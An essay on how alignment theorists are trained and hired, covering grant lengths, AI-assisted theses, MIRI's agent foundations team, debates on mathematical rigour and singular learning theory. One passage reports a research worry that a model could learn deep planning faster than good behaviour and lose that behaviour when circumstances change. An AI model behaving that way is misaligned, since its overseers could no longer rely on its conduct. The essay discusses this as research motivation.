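Grant length matters a great deal for slow work. Suppose a theorist needs three years of funding and each renewal application has an 80% chance of success. With six-month grants, the theorist has to win five renewals in a row and has only a 33% chance of lasting the three years. The chance is 64% with one-year grants and 80% with two-year grants.

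Theorists also need results to show at each renewal. Dovetail's theorem about reward maximisers appeared about seventeen months after Altair first advertised for fellows, so a theorist on six-month grants would have had to apply for renewal twice before having the theorem. AFFINE's organisers blame this pressure for pushing newcomers towards easy problems. A two-year grant removes most of the pressure for roughly the first eighteen months, which makes the longer grants that Iliad helps to arrange much more useful than the shorter ones.

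Philosophers who work on alignment can also publish in ordinary philosophy journals, and those papers count towards getting an ordinary philosophy job. For example, a philosophy department can assess Thornley's article on shutting agents down without caring about AI. But few fellows could write such an article in ten weeks, and the Alignment Journal is too new for acceptance there to impress a department.

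### What became of the theory fellows?

Fellowships usually report outcomes for all their fellows together, so it is hard to tell how theorists fare. MATS gave extensions to about 80% of recent applicants across its tracks. If a seventh of the applicants were theorists and only half of them received extensions, the overall figure would still be 80% as long as 85% of the other applicants received them.

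Two small groups, Altair's first four fellows and Demski's four mentees from AI Safety Camp, consisted only of theorists. Two of Altair's fellows, Harwood and Faustino, and two of Demski's mentees coauthored papers with their mentors, so at least four of the eight went on to publish. That is encouraging, but the mentors had chosen people who seemed likely to continue, and coauthorship does not provide an income. Nor does it show how many of the eight could have found a post with someone who did not already know them.

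Someone who doesn't know a theorist has to judge them on evidence, which has mostly meant their written work. Mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about what such work still shows about its author.

### What a thesis used to prove

A strong mathematics thesis once almost always required technical skill, persistence and some judgment about the field, so a reader could infer that its author had all three. Koberda argues that this inference no longer holds, because in some cases people can get research-level mathematics out of a model while contributing surprisingly little themselves.

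The doubt extends to students who never use AI, since a reader cannot tell from a finished document how it was produced. Koberda thinks rules about disclosing AI use may be worth having but cannot restore the old inference.

AI could make a strong thesis much weaker evidence that a candidate has become a mathematician, even though the mathematics in it may be better than ever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidates have really become mathematicians and that 90% of these produce a strong thesis. If only 10% of the others do, a committee that sees a strong thesis can be 90% sure that its author has become a mathematician. If AI raises that 10% to 80%, the committee can be only 53% sure, barely more than the 50% it started with.

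The old inference also had weaknesses. A generous supervisor could suggest the problem, the method and the key lemma, and readers outside the department would see only the student's name. Koberda calls the completely independent researcher a myth for much the same reason, and thinks a thesis should show *intellectual agency*, which includes choosing worthwhile questions, rejecting bad suggestions from people and machines, and knowing when to ask an expert. Intellectual agency overlaps heavily with research judgment, and Koberda insists that it requires technical skill. Someone who uses AI all day can have far more of it than someone who works alone on a supervisor's question.

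Koberda would still require a thesis with a substantial mathematical contribution. In it, the student would also explain where the ideas came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the result, and which tasks a machine did. Because a student could also get a model to write a convincing story about failed approaches, Koberda wants the oral defence to count for more than it usually does.

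### Asking the author

A mathematics defence is now often what Kontorovich calls a "nice, easy talk" on work the supervisor has already approved. Koberda would have examiners change an assumption and ask what fails, have the student reconstruct part of a proof, or ask why another approach would have been worse. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of geometers, also says that the defence should check that students fully command every new result in the thesis, and that students must know in advance what the examiners expect.

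Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, proposes asking such questions long before the defence, in existing exams. A written paper might include a flawed proof for the student to diagnose, or a theorem with a missing assumption. An oral examiner might ask whether a definition is too weak, too strong or circular. Glickenstein used a language model to organise the argument and draft the prose, then revised all of it and took responsibility for the claims. The paper itself therefore illustrates the need for such questions, since a reader would have to ask them to find out how well its author understands the subject.

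To continue the invented example, suppose 90% of the real mathematicians and 20% of the others could pass a searching oral exam. A committee that was 53% sure after reading the thesis that a candidate was a real mathematician would be about 84% sure after the candidate passed the exam. The exam would restore most of the confidence lost because of AI, if the examiners knew the subject well enough to ask good questions.

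The exam would also introduce new mistakes. Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and nerves affect how people perform, and in the conversation with Kontorovich he worries about rewarding the eloquence of native speakers. Kontorovich agrees, sees no complete fix, and expects departments that hire for charm to fall in the rankings. Rankings change slowly, though, so they wouldn't help a candidate who loses a job to a smoother talker this year. Koberda's suggestion of using several examiners and published standards would help more.

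Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments stop treating papers alone as decisive and base hiring more on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussions, mentoring, joint work and oral exams. Someone who is nervous for an hour may be impressive over a month. Bluffing for that long is also much harder, and colleagues can see which problems a person drops and why. But a month takes far more of everyone's time than an interview, and it favours people who already have access to a good department. Koberda sees a related danger in judging people by qualities such as taste, because a few famous mathematicians could end up deciding who has it.

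### What should hiring committees credit?

Journals are leaving much of the work of judging a researcher's contribution to AI-assisted papers to employers. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), who sits on several editorial boards, writes that a consensus is forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced. Baker agrees, but asks who will then judge the human contribution. Hiring committees have traditionally relied on journal prestige, so they may end up relying on editors who have decided not to assess that contribution.

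Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) held two meetings about such questions in autumn 2026. At the first, 24 mathematicians drew up recommendations for doctoral programmes. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) offers these as a starting point for discussion in each department. At the second, on 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry gave direct advice on hiring.

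Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) keeps deep expertise at the centre of hiring but widens the evidence for it. Mathematicians have mainly measured achievement by theorems, and have given most of the credit to whoever proved a result first. The participants want departments to move away from this, especially where AI could produce the argument with little effort. They would give explicit credit for several other kinds of work:

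- explanations that simplify an argument or turn a machine's proof into something people can read
- new questions and conjectures
- formal proofs and the shared libraries they depend on
- independent proofs and partial progress, even if an AI has since done the same thing

The first item would help beginners in alignment theory, such as Dovetail's first fellows, who had produced explainers but no papers by the end of their programme. The last item would protect a student who solved one case of a problem a week before a model solved every case.

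The participants also suggest new application materials, such as explanatory videos and statements about communication, and would let candidates leave out their future research plans for now. Leaving out the plans seems sensible when nobody knows which problems will still be open in a year. The new materials are less convincing evidence than answers to live questions, because a candidate can get AI to write a communication statement as easily as a proof, and can rehearse a video from a script. Reviewing them would also take time, and the participants acknowledge that their changes may temporarily burden faculty.

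### What young mathematicians expect

A student decides whether to be patient by guessing what the job market will be like in several years. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), the MIT mathematicians Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff asked early-career researchers what they expected. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most were in the United States and worked in pure mathematics.

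Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only 9% said it had risen. It also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that 76.3% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, while 6.9% expected it to make one easier to get. It also reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8% had decided to.

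The survey spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say that nobody should treat it as rigorous data. The question about staying recorded only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 60% to 10%. On the other hand, almost all the responses arrived before OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and that release is unlikely to have made students more optimistic.

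These expectations could do harm even if they turn out to be wrong, because a student who doubts that there will be a post in 2031 has less reason to spend two years on a hard problem now. Several respondents were also unsure what the posts would reward. One feared that employers would expect people to produce dozens of papers they did not fully understand. Another imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of computing for a professor and a $40,000 postdoc. A third was considering a move into AI safety, which Etingof and Gerovitch also name as a promising source of work for mathematicians. If many others follow, alignment theory will get more trained applicants, but their arrival will not create more posts.

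One story from the survey illustrates a problem with hiring on the basis of long acquaintance. A research group showed its unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who then put one of the problems to an AI and sent the resulting proof to the group's leader. The group had agreed to work on the problem largely without AI. According to Radar Digital, some respondents now avoid publicising unfinished work. Mathematicians learn how somebody thinks from talks and conversations about such work, so candidates may become more guarded just as committees start to depend on seeing them think aloud.

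### Hiring someone after ten weeks

Koberda's doubt applies more strongly to a fellowship paper than to a thesis. A thesis comes with years of courses, exams and meetings, some of which took place without AI. A ten-week project often produces an explainer or a modest extension of a known theorem, and models are good at both. An employer cannot tell from the paper whether the fellow understood it or mostly supervised an AI.

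An employer can often find out whether a candidate understands a result by asking a question live. In the theorem that Cifuentes extended, an observer learns how often a lever opens a door by letting an agent choose between two goals. The extended version requires the agent to do more than half as well as the best possible agent. An employer could ask a candidate with a result of this kind why the threshold is half. Exactly one of the goals will come true, so an agent that chose by tossing a coin would succeed half the time. That is at least half as well as any agent could do, but the observer would learn nothing from its choices. A candidate who sees this can also work out that with three goals, exactly one of which will come true, a random choice succeeds a third of the time. Someone who had only read the abstract would probably get stuck at the first question.

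It is harder to test whether a candidate can tell which theorems matter. Two interviewers who disagree about whether capable agents have complete preferences might judge the same answer in opposite ways. A small institute could have them interview the candidate together and ask each to mark how well the candidate handled the other's objection. This would take an afternoon and would be close to how philosophers examine a thesis whose conclusion they reject.

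Ten weeks may be too short to learn research, but they give a fellow's mentor better evidence for a hiring decision than an interview can. Demski spends about thirty hours with each fellow, counting group meetings, and can see how the fellow chose a topic, what happened when a definition failed, and whether the fellow could explain a proof without notes. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to use this kind of sustained interaction.

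Other employers get that evidence only through the mentor's reference. Hiring committees know from experience how far to trust a supervisor who has placed ten students, but many alignment mentors have placed none. The field is small enough that employers could soon learn whose praise to believe. Until then, a fellow's best chance of a job is often with the mentor, who may have no money to hire. A fellow whose mentor can't hire them leaves with a paper that other employers have good reason to discount and a reference they can't yet evaluate.

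## Which missing condition matters most?

The conditions can be roughly ranked by comparing cases that have some of them and lack others. Philosophy departments train philosophers who never agree on the answers, so a field can evidently do without such agreement. Gallian's students at Duluth proved publishable theorems in ten weeks, so beginners can learn at least part of research quickly if someone gives them a good problem.

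Two other cases each lacked a different condition. MIRI gave a small team salaries and time to work on agent foundations for about a decade, but the team's work got little outside review. In the late twentieth century, several celebrated mathematicians announced results without full proofs but kept their jobs, students and prestige.

### MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI made technical research its main work in 2013 and published *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* in 2014. Its researchers could then spend years on the agenda's problems on salary.

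In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess because much of it belonged to no academic subfield, so it organised its own review. MIRI chose five recent results it thought noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what another recruit might achieve, so the review is fairly informative about beginners.

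Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, assessed the written work. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it relates to safe AI. Overall, the reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

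This comparison is harsh, since the four written papers had seven authors between them, though one of the seven also ran MIRI. The review also had a large gap in its coverage of the fifth result, the imagined market for mathematical statements, which was probably the team's best. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, reviewed it, after a presentation.

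The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Most were machine learning researchers, so a supporter of MIRI could reply that they took for granted an approach MIRI considered dangerous. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

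MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the team had made progress. MIRI (2016) responded that the criticisms were generally reasonable. It added that if reviewers had missed a result's importance, the explanation might have been weak, or the importance might be hard to see from the papers alone. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called the reviews a very valuable record of experts' responses.

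MIRI's prediction was right, which is a problem for a field that has to train people. If a professor cannot see from a paper why a result matters, a newcomer probably can't either, and has to depend on long conversations with the few people who can explain it. Someone whose results were unimportant could also correctly make the same prediction.

Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment. A year later it recommended $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had first declined to give.

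### From secrecy to closure

Outsiders soon had less of MIRI's work to review. MIRI began exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations (MIRI, 2017). These involved building software to test researchers' intuitions, and Soares (2018) said in *2018 Update* that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. *2018 in Review* (MIRI, 2019) described nondisclosure as the default for MIRI's research overall. Some agent foundations work stayed public, and MIRI still pointed newcomers to a set of exercises by Scott Garrabrant.

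In his update, Soares also mentioned, almost in passing, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent could trust the successors it builds. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but he was not putting much time into writing papers. Until it appears, a student who wants to work on trust between agents cannot check the solution, build on it or be sure that the original problem is solved. A referee could not have helped, because no paper was available to review.

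People on the team probably largely agreed on what mattered. But Soares acknowledged that MIRI had required new researchers to fit its research taste extremely closely. A team that hires only people who already share its taste learns little about teaching that taste and has fewer members who would object if the taste were wrong.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the software programme had "largely failed", according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. The agent foundations team continued at the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it. By then the leadership thought the field very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as its new top priority.

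The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would give significant results soon enough. Senior leaders considered redirecting the team or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. In August, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) having been out of a job for a little over a month, with no funding yet. The decision process, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year.

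The team had ten years, twice as long as a doctorate, and produced ideas that people still use. It also produced mentors in Demski and Kosoy, who each wrote or co-wrote one of the papers in the 2016 review and now train newcomers. But the work never convinced most of Open Philanthropy's advisers, and its own sponsors eventually lost hope in it. We can't tell from one team whether more outside criticism would have turned it towards better problems or whether the problems were too hard for anybody.

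### When mathematicians relaxed proof

In the 1980s theoretical physicists, above all Edward Witten, began making striking mathematical claims using physical reasoning that fell short of proof. Senior mathematicians praised the work, and some of their colleagues started to imitate it. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn said such speculation could be very valuable but mathematicians needed to label it. They said an author without a full proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and leave a major share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof.

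Credit mattered to them because too little of it can create what they called dead areas. If a famous mathematician claims a theorem but leaves out much of the proof, someone has to supply the rest. That work earns far less credit as "filling in the details of a theorem by X" than as "verifying a conjecture of X", though the labour may be identical. People therefore avoid it, and nobody can safely build on the theorem.

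Jaffe had seen something similar in 1973, when two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result in quantum field theory that he and two colleagues were also trying to establish. Jaffe's group stopped its own work, resumed it when no proof had appeared after two years, and eventually found two proofs. The Russians later retracted their announcement. Established professors could absorb a two-year interruption, but an American doctoral student would have lost about half the time available for research.

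Jaffe and Quinn made a more direct claim about students. They argued that successful speculators nearly always have a solid background in disciplined work, which is where their intuition and taste come from. They said that students are drawn to the glamour of speculation and try to start there, but most fail, and some end up able to do little more than "manipulate jargon". This is plausible, and something similar might happen to a newcomer who spends a month on the concept of agency without having proved anything. But Jaffe and Quinn gave no figures and described no actual student.

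Their best historical evidence is about whole fields. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation, and in 1946 André Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in the subject. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), the historian Jeremy Gray agreed that the school declined but pointed out that its apparent lack of rigour is a modern perception, and that at the time it seemed to offer a rich mixture of results and problems.

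Other mathematicians replied in the same collection. Michael Atiyah accepted that the border with physics was hazardous for a student who wanted a safe thesis, but thought it would be irresistible to one who wanted excitement. Karen Uhlenbeck thought the article had the influence on young people backwards. She wrote that students often come to mathematics for its beauty and certainty, and are hard to persuade that messy examples have value. She thought a lack of breadth stifles more mathematicians than rigour does. Benoit Mandelbrot described brilliant young people who could not stand the strict style of the French Bourbaki group and gave up mathematics.

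Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) that they had not meant to warn students off speculative areas. Both had sought out such areas as students and did not regret it. They worried about students who imitate speculation without understanding how it differs from ordinary mathematics, and they expected this to go badly for anyone without extraordinary talent.

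### Thurston's two fields

Jaffe and Quinn had criticised William Thurston, among others. They cited his theorem on the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces as a grand insight whose proof he never fully published, and said it had become a roadblock for many researchers. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) by comparing that episode with an earlier one.

As a graduate student and just afterwards, Thurston worked on foliations, which are ways of splitting a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into foliations because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying them, although plenty of interesting questions remained.

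Thurston gave two reasons. His papers relied on background he had picked up in conversation and did not explain, so newcomers found them very hard to get into. People also wanted their own understanding and credit for their own theorems, while he had mostly been giving them answers.

He therefore did almost the reverse with three-dimensional spaces. He sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained his ways of thinking, and did not rush to state or publish every theorem he could prove. Others found their own proofs, and the subject flourished.

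Thurston was defending his own record, and the second subject may have been richer. Still, students left foliations even though the field had reliable proofs, which suggests that such proofs are not enough to keep students in a field.

Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about generalising from what had worked for him, and that most people depend on the written literature. They cited Gray's remark that speculation disadvantages everyone who works away from the main centres, because they cannot hear how far the experts discount a claim. Thurston had trained at one of the main centres, Berkeley. When he arrived as a student, he did not really understand what a proof was, and he learned which results to trust partly by asking people, who could explain them or send him to someone else. A fellow who meets a mentor online for an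 hour a week has far fewer people to ask.

René Thom, another of the mathematicians whom Jaffe and Quinn had criticised, called their account of his career fairly accurate. Until 1958 he had worked among colleagues, including Henri Cartan and Jean-Pierre Serre, who helped him stay acceptably rigorous. Then he won a Fields Medal and gave way to his natural tendencies, with results he called "eventually disastrous". Thom still had time, problems and a post but, if we take his word for it, he had mostly lost the people who made him justify what he wrote.

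### Agreement in graduate departments

These cases involve very unusual people, but *The Structure of Scientific Fields and the Functioning of University Graduate Departments* (Lodahl and Gordon, 1972) covers ordinary departments. It reports a survey of professors in 80 American university departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science, which tested Thomas Kuhn's idea that sciences differ in how far their members share a framework of theories and methods.

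Professors rated agreement as much higher in physics and chemistry than in sociology and political science. The physicists and chemists also agreed more about course content. Lodahl and Gordon concluded that agreement makes a department's research and teaching more effective. If professors already agree on what a second-year student should know, they can spend their time with the student on something else.

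The comparison has a weakness, since physics and chemistry also differ from the social sciences in money, equipment and much else. It also relied on professors' reports rather than measures of what their students could later do. But it fits the experience of those mentors in alignment theory who spend the weekly hour explaining background that nobody has agreed on or written down.

### The cases side by side

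| Case | Time | Problems | Agreement | Outside review | Jobs | Outcome for learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy doctorate | Years | Old debates | Weak on answers, better on quality | Journals | University posts, too few | Departments keep producing philosophers |
| Duluth | About ten weeks | Hand-picked | Strong | Journals | A route into doctorates | Published theorems, but little practice in choosing problems |
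| MIRI's team | About ten years | Its own agenda | Mostly inside the team | Little | One employer | Some lasting ideas and a few later mentors |
| Speculative mathematics | Years | Plenty | Weaker than usual on proof | Journals, with unclear standards | University posts and prestige | Disputed |
| Dovetail's fellowship | Ten weeks to several months | Mentors' suggestions | Strong on proofs, weak on relevance | Little | Few | Explainers, small results and an occasional theorem |

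The table can rule out some simple claims, such as that ten years and a salary are enough, but it can't show how much each condition matters. It has only five rows, while five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. The people in it are also highly selected and might have done well almost anywhere. Gallian picked exceptional undergraduates, and MIRI wanted what Soares called a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician.

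### The case for each ranking

People who think time matters most can argue that the other conditions have hardly any effect in ten weeks. A journal's report arrives after the fellow has left, and the fellow has no sustained work to show an employer yet. But MIRI's history shows that time isn't enough. Duluth is a partial exception to the need for more time, because students there learned a good deal in one summer.

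They could do so because Gallian's problems could be answered quickly, which is the best argument for putting problems first. The theorem Cifuentes proved quickly at Dovetail also started from someone else's precise result. The physicist Albert Schwarz suggested another source of problems in his reply to Jaffe and Quinn. He thought that filling the gaps in certain heuristic papers would be an extremely valuable part of a student's education. Alignment theory has many half-finished arguments that students could complete in the same way. But MIRI's team had plenty of problems and lacked ones whose solutions other people would recognise, so a longer list of the same kind would not have helped much.

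Thom's story supports putting review first, and so does the decade in which nobody corrected the claim about coherence theorems. The 2016 review is more ambiguous. Its reviewers were most impressed by a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on software for checking proofs, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. That paper appeared at an established conference on the subject. The reviewers seem to have recognised skill most easily where another field had already set the standard, so a student who wanted their approval would have been wise to move towards that field. The reviewers found it hard to judge whether that would have been good for alignment.

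The history of foliation theory is the best evidence that jobs, or at least the credit that leads to jobs, matter most. The subject had open questions, sound theorems and referees, but students still left when they thought they had too little to gain by staying. Salaried people also do most of the refereeing, teaching and listing of problems. MIRI's researchers had salaries, but all from one employer, so when two sponsors changed their minds, the team had no other employer to turn to.

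A good mentor may matter more than any of the missing conditions. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought supervision alone would have made an unsupervised student substantially more productive. A good mentor also makes up for several missing conditions by suggesting a problem, criticising the draft and recommending the fellow to an employer.

This is a strong argument, but "supervised" probably meant more to the advisers than a weekly meeting. A student with a supervisor in a computer science department also has courses, colleagues, and conferences that will reject a weak paper. Mentors also need time to learn the field. Demski and Kosoy had worked on these problems for years before they mentored the fellows described earlier. One reason so few people can mentor now is that so few had the time and money to learn ten years ago.

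### How much is another year worth?

A rough calculation helps to compare time with criticism. Suppose that to learn to choose problems, a learner has to finish an attempt and then get a verdict on its relevance that they can trust. On the earlier guess, each attempt takes six months. The number of useful lessons is the number of finished attempts multiplied by the share that get such a verdict. The shares below are invented.

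| Arrangement | Finished attempts | Share with a trustworthy verdict | Useful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks, good critics | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Ten weeks and a year's extension, good critics | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| The same time, poor critics | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Three and a half years, poor critics | 7 | 20% | 1.4 |
| Three and a half years, good critics | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |

On these figures, criticism doesn't help until the learner has time to finish something. This slightly understates the value of mentors, whose predictions help from the first week, although predictions are not results. After the first year, criticism matters more than time. A fellow with 14 months and good critics learns slightly more than one with three and a half years and poor critics.

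That last comparison depends on how bad the poor critics are. If 40% of their verdicts were trustworthy, the longer period would be clearly better, yielding 2.8 lessons. The conclusion that ten weeks is too short is much firmer, unless the problem yields answers as quickly as Gallian's did.

For a fellow starting now, the most important missing condition is probably time, until they have had about a year. After that, it is informed criticism of whether their work is relevant, from someone other than the mentor. MIRI's team had far more than a year, and the table suggests that a team could learn less than one would hope in a decade with few outside critics.

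### Conditions that need one another

The missing condition that matters most to one fellow may not be the one that matters most to the field, because the field has to produce the critics. A shortage of critics can limit funding for researchers, which in turn limits the supply of future critics. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, remained unconvinced, and declined to make the larger grant that would have paid for four to six more researchers. Some of those researchers might by now have been qualified to judge such work.

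Referees in turn need shared standards, which take a long time to develop. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true. Still others should have taken two minutes, but nobody there had the background to follow them in under an hour. He spent years teaching people that background through a graduate course, the mailing list and many talks. A referee who received the finished proof in 1980 would have struggled to assess it.

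People can spend years like that only if somebody pays them, and employers from outside the field want referees to tell them whom to pay. University mathematicians rarely notice this circular dependence because earlier generations of paid mathematicians supply the referees, and because teaching pays the salaries even when people disagree about which research matters. In alignment theory, a donor has to pay before there is much credible review, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded MIRI despite having doubts.

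For the field, then, the best candidate is jobs that last several years and do not all depend on the same few people's opinion of the agenda. This judgement is less certain than the one about fellows, because MIRI offered the longest-lasting posts in agent foundations and they did not lead to a settled set of standards or a second employer. But MIRI's research was partly secret for some of that time, and its team was small and chosen for its agreement. Researchers at several different employers, who had to convince one another, might have done better.

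## Which conditions can be rebuilt?

Donors can now create jobs in alignment theory within weeks. In 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit in Berkeley. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016, the same grantmaker gave MIRI $500,000.

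Six weeks is too short to produce experienced referees or a common view of which theorems matter. Someone who wants these can build them, as the founders of the Alignment Journal are doing with refereeing, or borrow them from a field that already has them. Borrowing is usually faster, but the learner then also has to meet that field's standards.

### Borrowed doctoral places

The simplest way to borrow these conditions is to fund a student to do alignment research in an ordinary doctoral programme, which provides courses, a committee, colleagues and a degree. The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship pays tuition, fees and a $40,000 annual stipend for five years, plus a $10,000 research fund, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The stipend alone comes to $200,000 per student.

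The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists 17 fellows, eight from 2022 and nine from the four years since. It did not take applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. It has also paused its award for researchers who already have a doctorate, which pays $80,000 a year (Future of Life Institute, *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*) for up to three years (University at Albany, *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*).

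The other main award has become less generous. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, offered its 2025 cohort up to $40,000 a year plus tuition, renewable until the end of the doctorate. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that 14 of 240 applicants won places the following year. All 14 got money for conferences and computing, but only the top 1% of applicants, presumably two or three people, could also get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for at most three years. The notice for the next round, *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, mentions budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing but no living stipend. Such budgets help students who already have funded places, but they don't give anyone more time.

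Most American departments already fund their doctoral students, so a full award mainly gives them more freedom. A mathematics student who wins one can teach less, and a computer science student doesn't have to work on whatever grant pays for the supervisor's laboratory. But that freedom has limits. None of the 14 Cooperative AI fellows describes being in a mathematics or philosophy department, and most are computer scientists of some kind. The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers by its doctoral fellows and their groups, and nearly all are about language models, although 11 come from a single laboratory. A theorist in a computer science department can find plenty of referees and employers by switching to experiments.

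Caspar Oesterheld, a Buterin fellow from 2023, published on decision theory while at Carnegie Mellon. He was also assistant director of a laboratory there that studied the foundations of cooperation between AI systems, so he had colleagues who valued theory. A donor who wants to support theorists should probably assess the laboratory before assessing the student.

The Buterin award also restricts a theorist's choice of jobs. A fellow who joins Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of finishing must give half of all pay to charity. The Institute set this condition because it thinks such moves do more harm than good, but AI companies are among the few employers of alignment theorists.

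### Murfet's students in Melbourne

The best example of a mathematics department hosting alignment theory came about more or less by accident. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, describes how in a podcast interview, AXRP's *31* (2024). He opened a book by Sumio Watanabe that claimed algebraic geometry, the study of shapes given by polynomial equations, was useful for statistics. He thought that couldn't be true and put the book away, but came back to it later.

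Watanabe's subject, singular learning theory, starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. After *n* examples, an idealised learner that weighs every setting by its probability scores each family of similar settings at roughly *nL* + λ log *n* and favours the lowest score. *L* is the average error per example, and λ measures how complicated the solution is, with smaller values when more of the nearby settings do equally well.

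Suppose a crude solution has λ = 2, while an accurate one has λ = 12 but makes 0.1 less error per example. The accurate solution overtakes the crude one once 0.1*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, at about 650 examples. The learner therefore keeps the crude solution until around that point, then switches fairly abruptly. Calculating λ for a real model requires advanced geometry, so a pure mathematician could contribute.

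Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in alignment, emailed Murfet to ask how the theory applied to it, but Murfet missed the message. When Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, talking to people, and noticing how fast AI was improving. By mid-2023 he had proposed using the theory to track how structure forms in a network during training, much as a biologist studies how an embryo develops.

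One reason to track it is a worry Murfet takes from Nate Soares, that a model may learn from its training data to plan and reason far more deeply than it learns to behave well. If circumstances change, the good behaviour might be the first thing it loses. Murfet admitted that his proposal was quite speculative in 2023, partly because nobody knew how closely real training resembles the idealised learner.

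The department supplied nearly everything except the judgement that the theory might be relevant to alignment. It paid Murfet to teach and provided students who knew the mathematics. One master's student he co-supervised wrote a thesis on abrupt changes in neural networks while taking courses in algebraic geometry and functional analysis. Such students got a recognised degree whether or not the theory helped with alignment, and the arrangement probably cost alignment donors very little. The idea that the theory might be relevant came from Oldenziel's emails and from conversations, above all with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared more about alignment than anyone else around Murfet. ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel* lists a 2025 journal paper on stages of learning that he and Murfet wrote with four others.

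A mathematics department also draws students towards mathematics, since mathematicians examine the thesis and the obvious next step is a doctorate in the subject. Waring's master's thesis at Melbourne applied Watanabe's theory to finding computer programs automatically (*Thomas Waring*). Waring then worked on conservation and biosecurity and is now a doctoral student in Rome, recently interested in logic, computation and geometry. That may be an excellent outcome for Waring, but alignment theory seems to have gained little. One career can't show how often this happens.

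The department eventually lost its supervisor too. Murfet said he had done mathematics to add a brick to a shared wall, perhaps decades before somebody else would have added it. He found this hard to keep up once he believed that a machine would soon do the same work for a few cents. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, and has since helped found Resolution. Melbourne can still teach algebraic geometry, but new students can no longer go there to connect it to alignment under his supervision.

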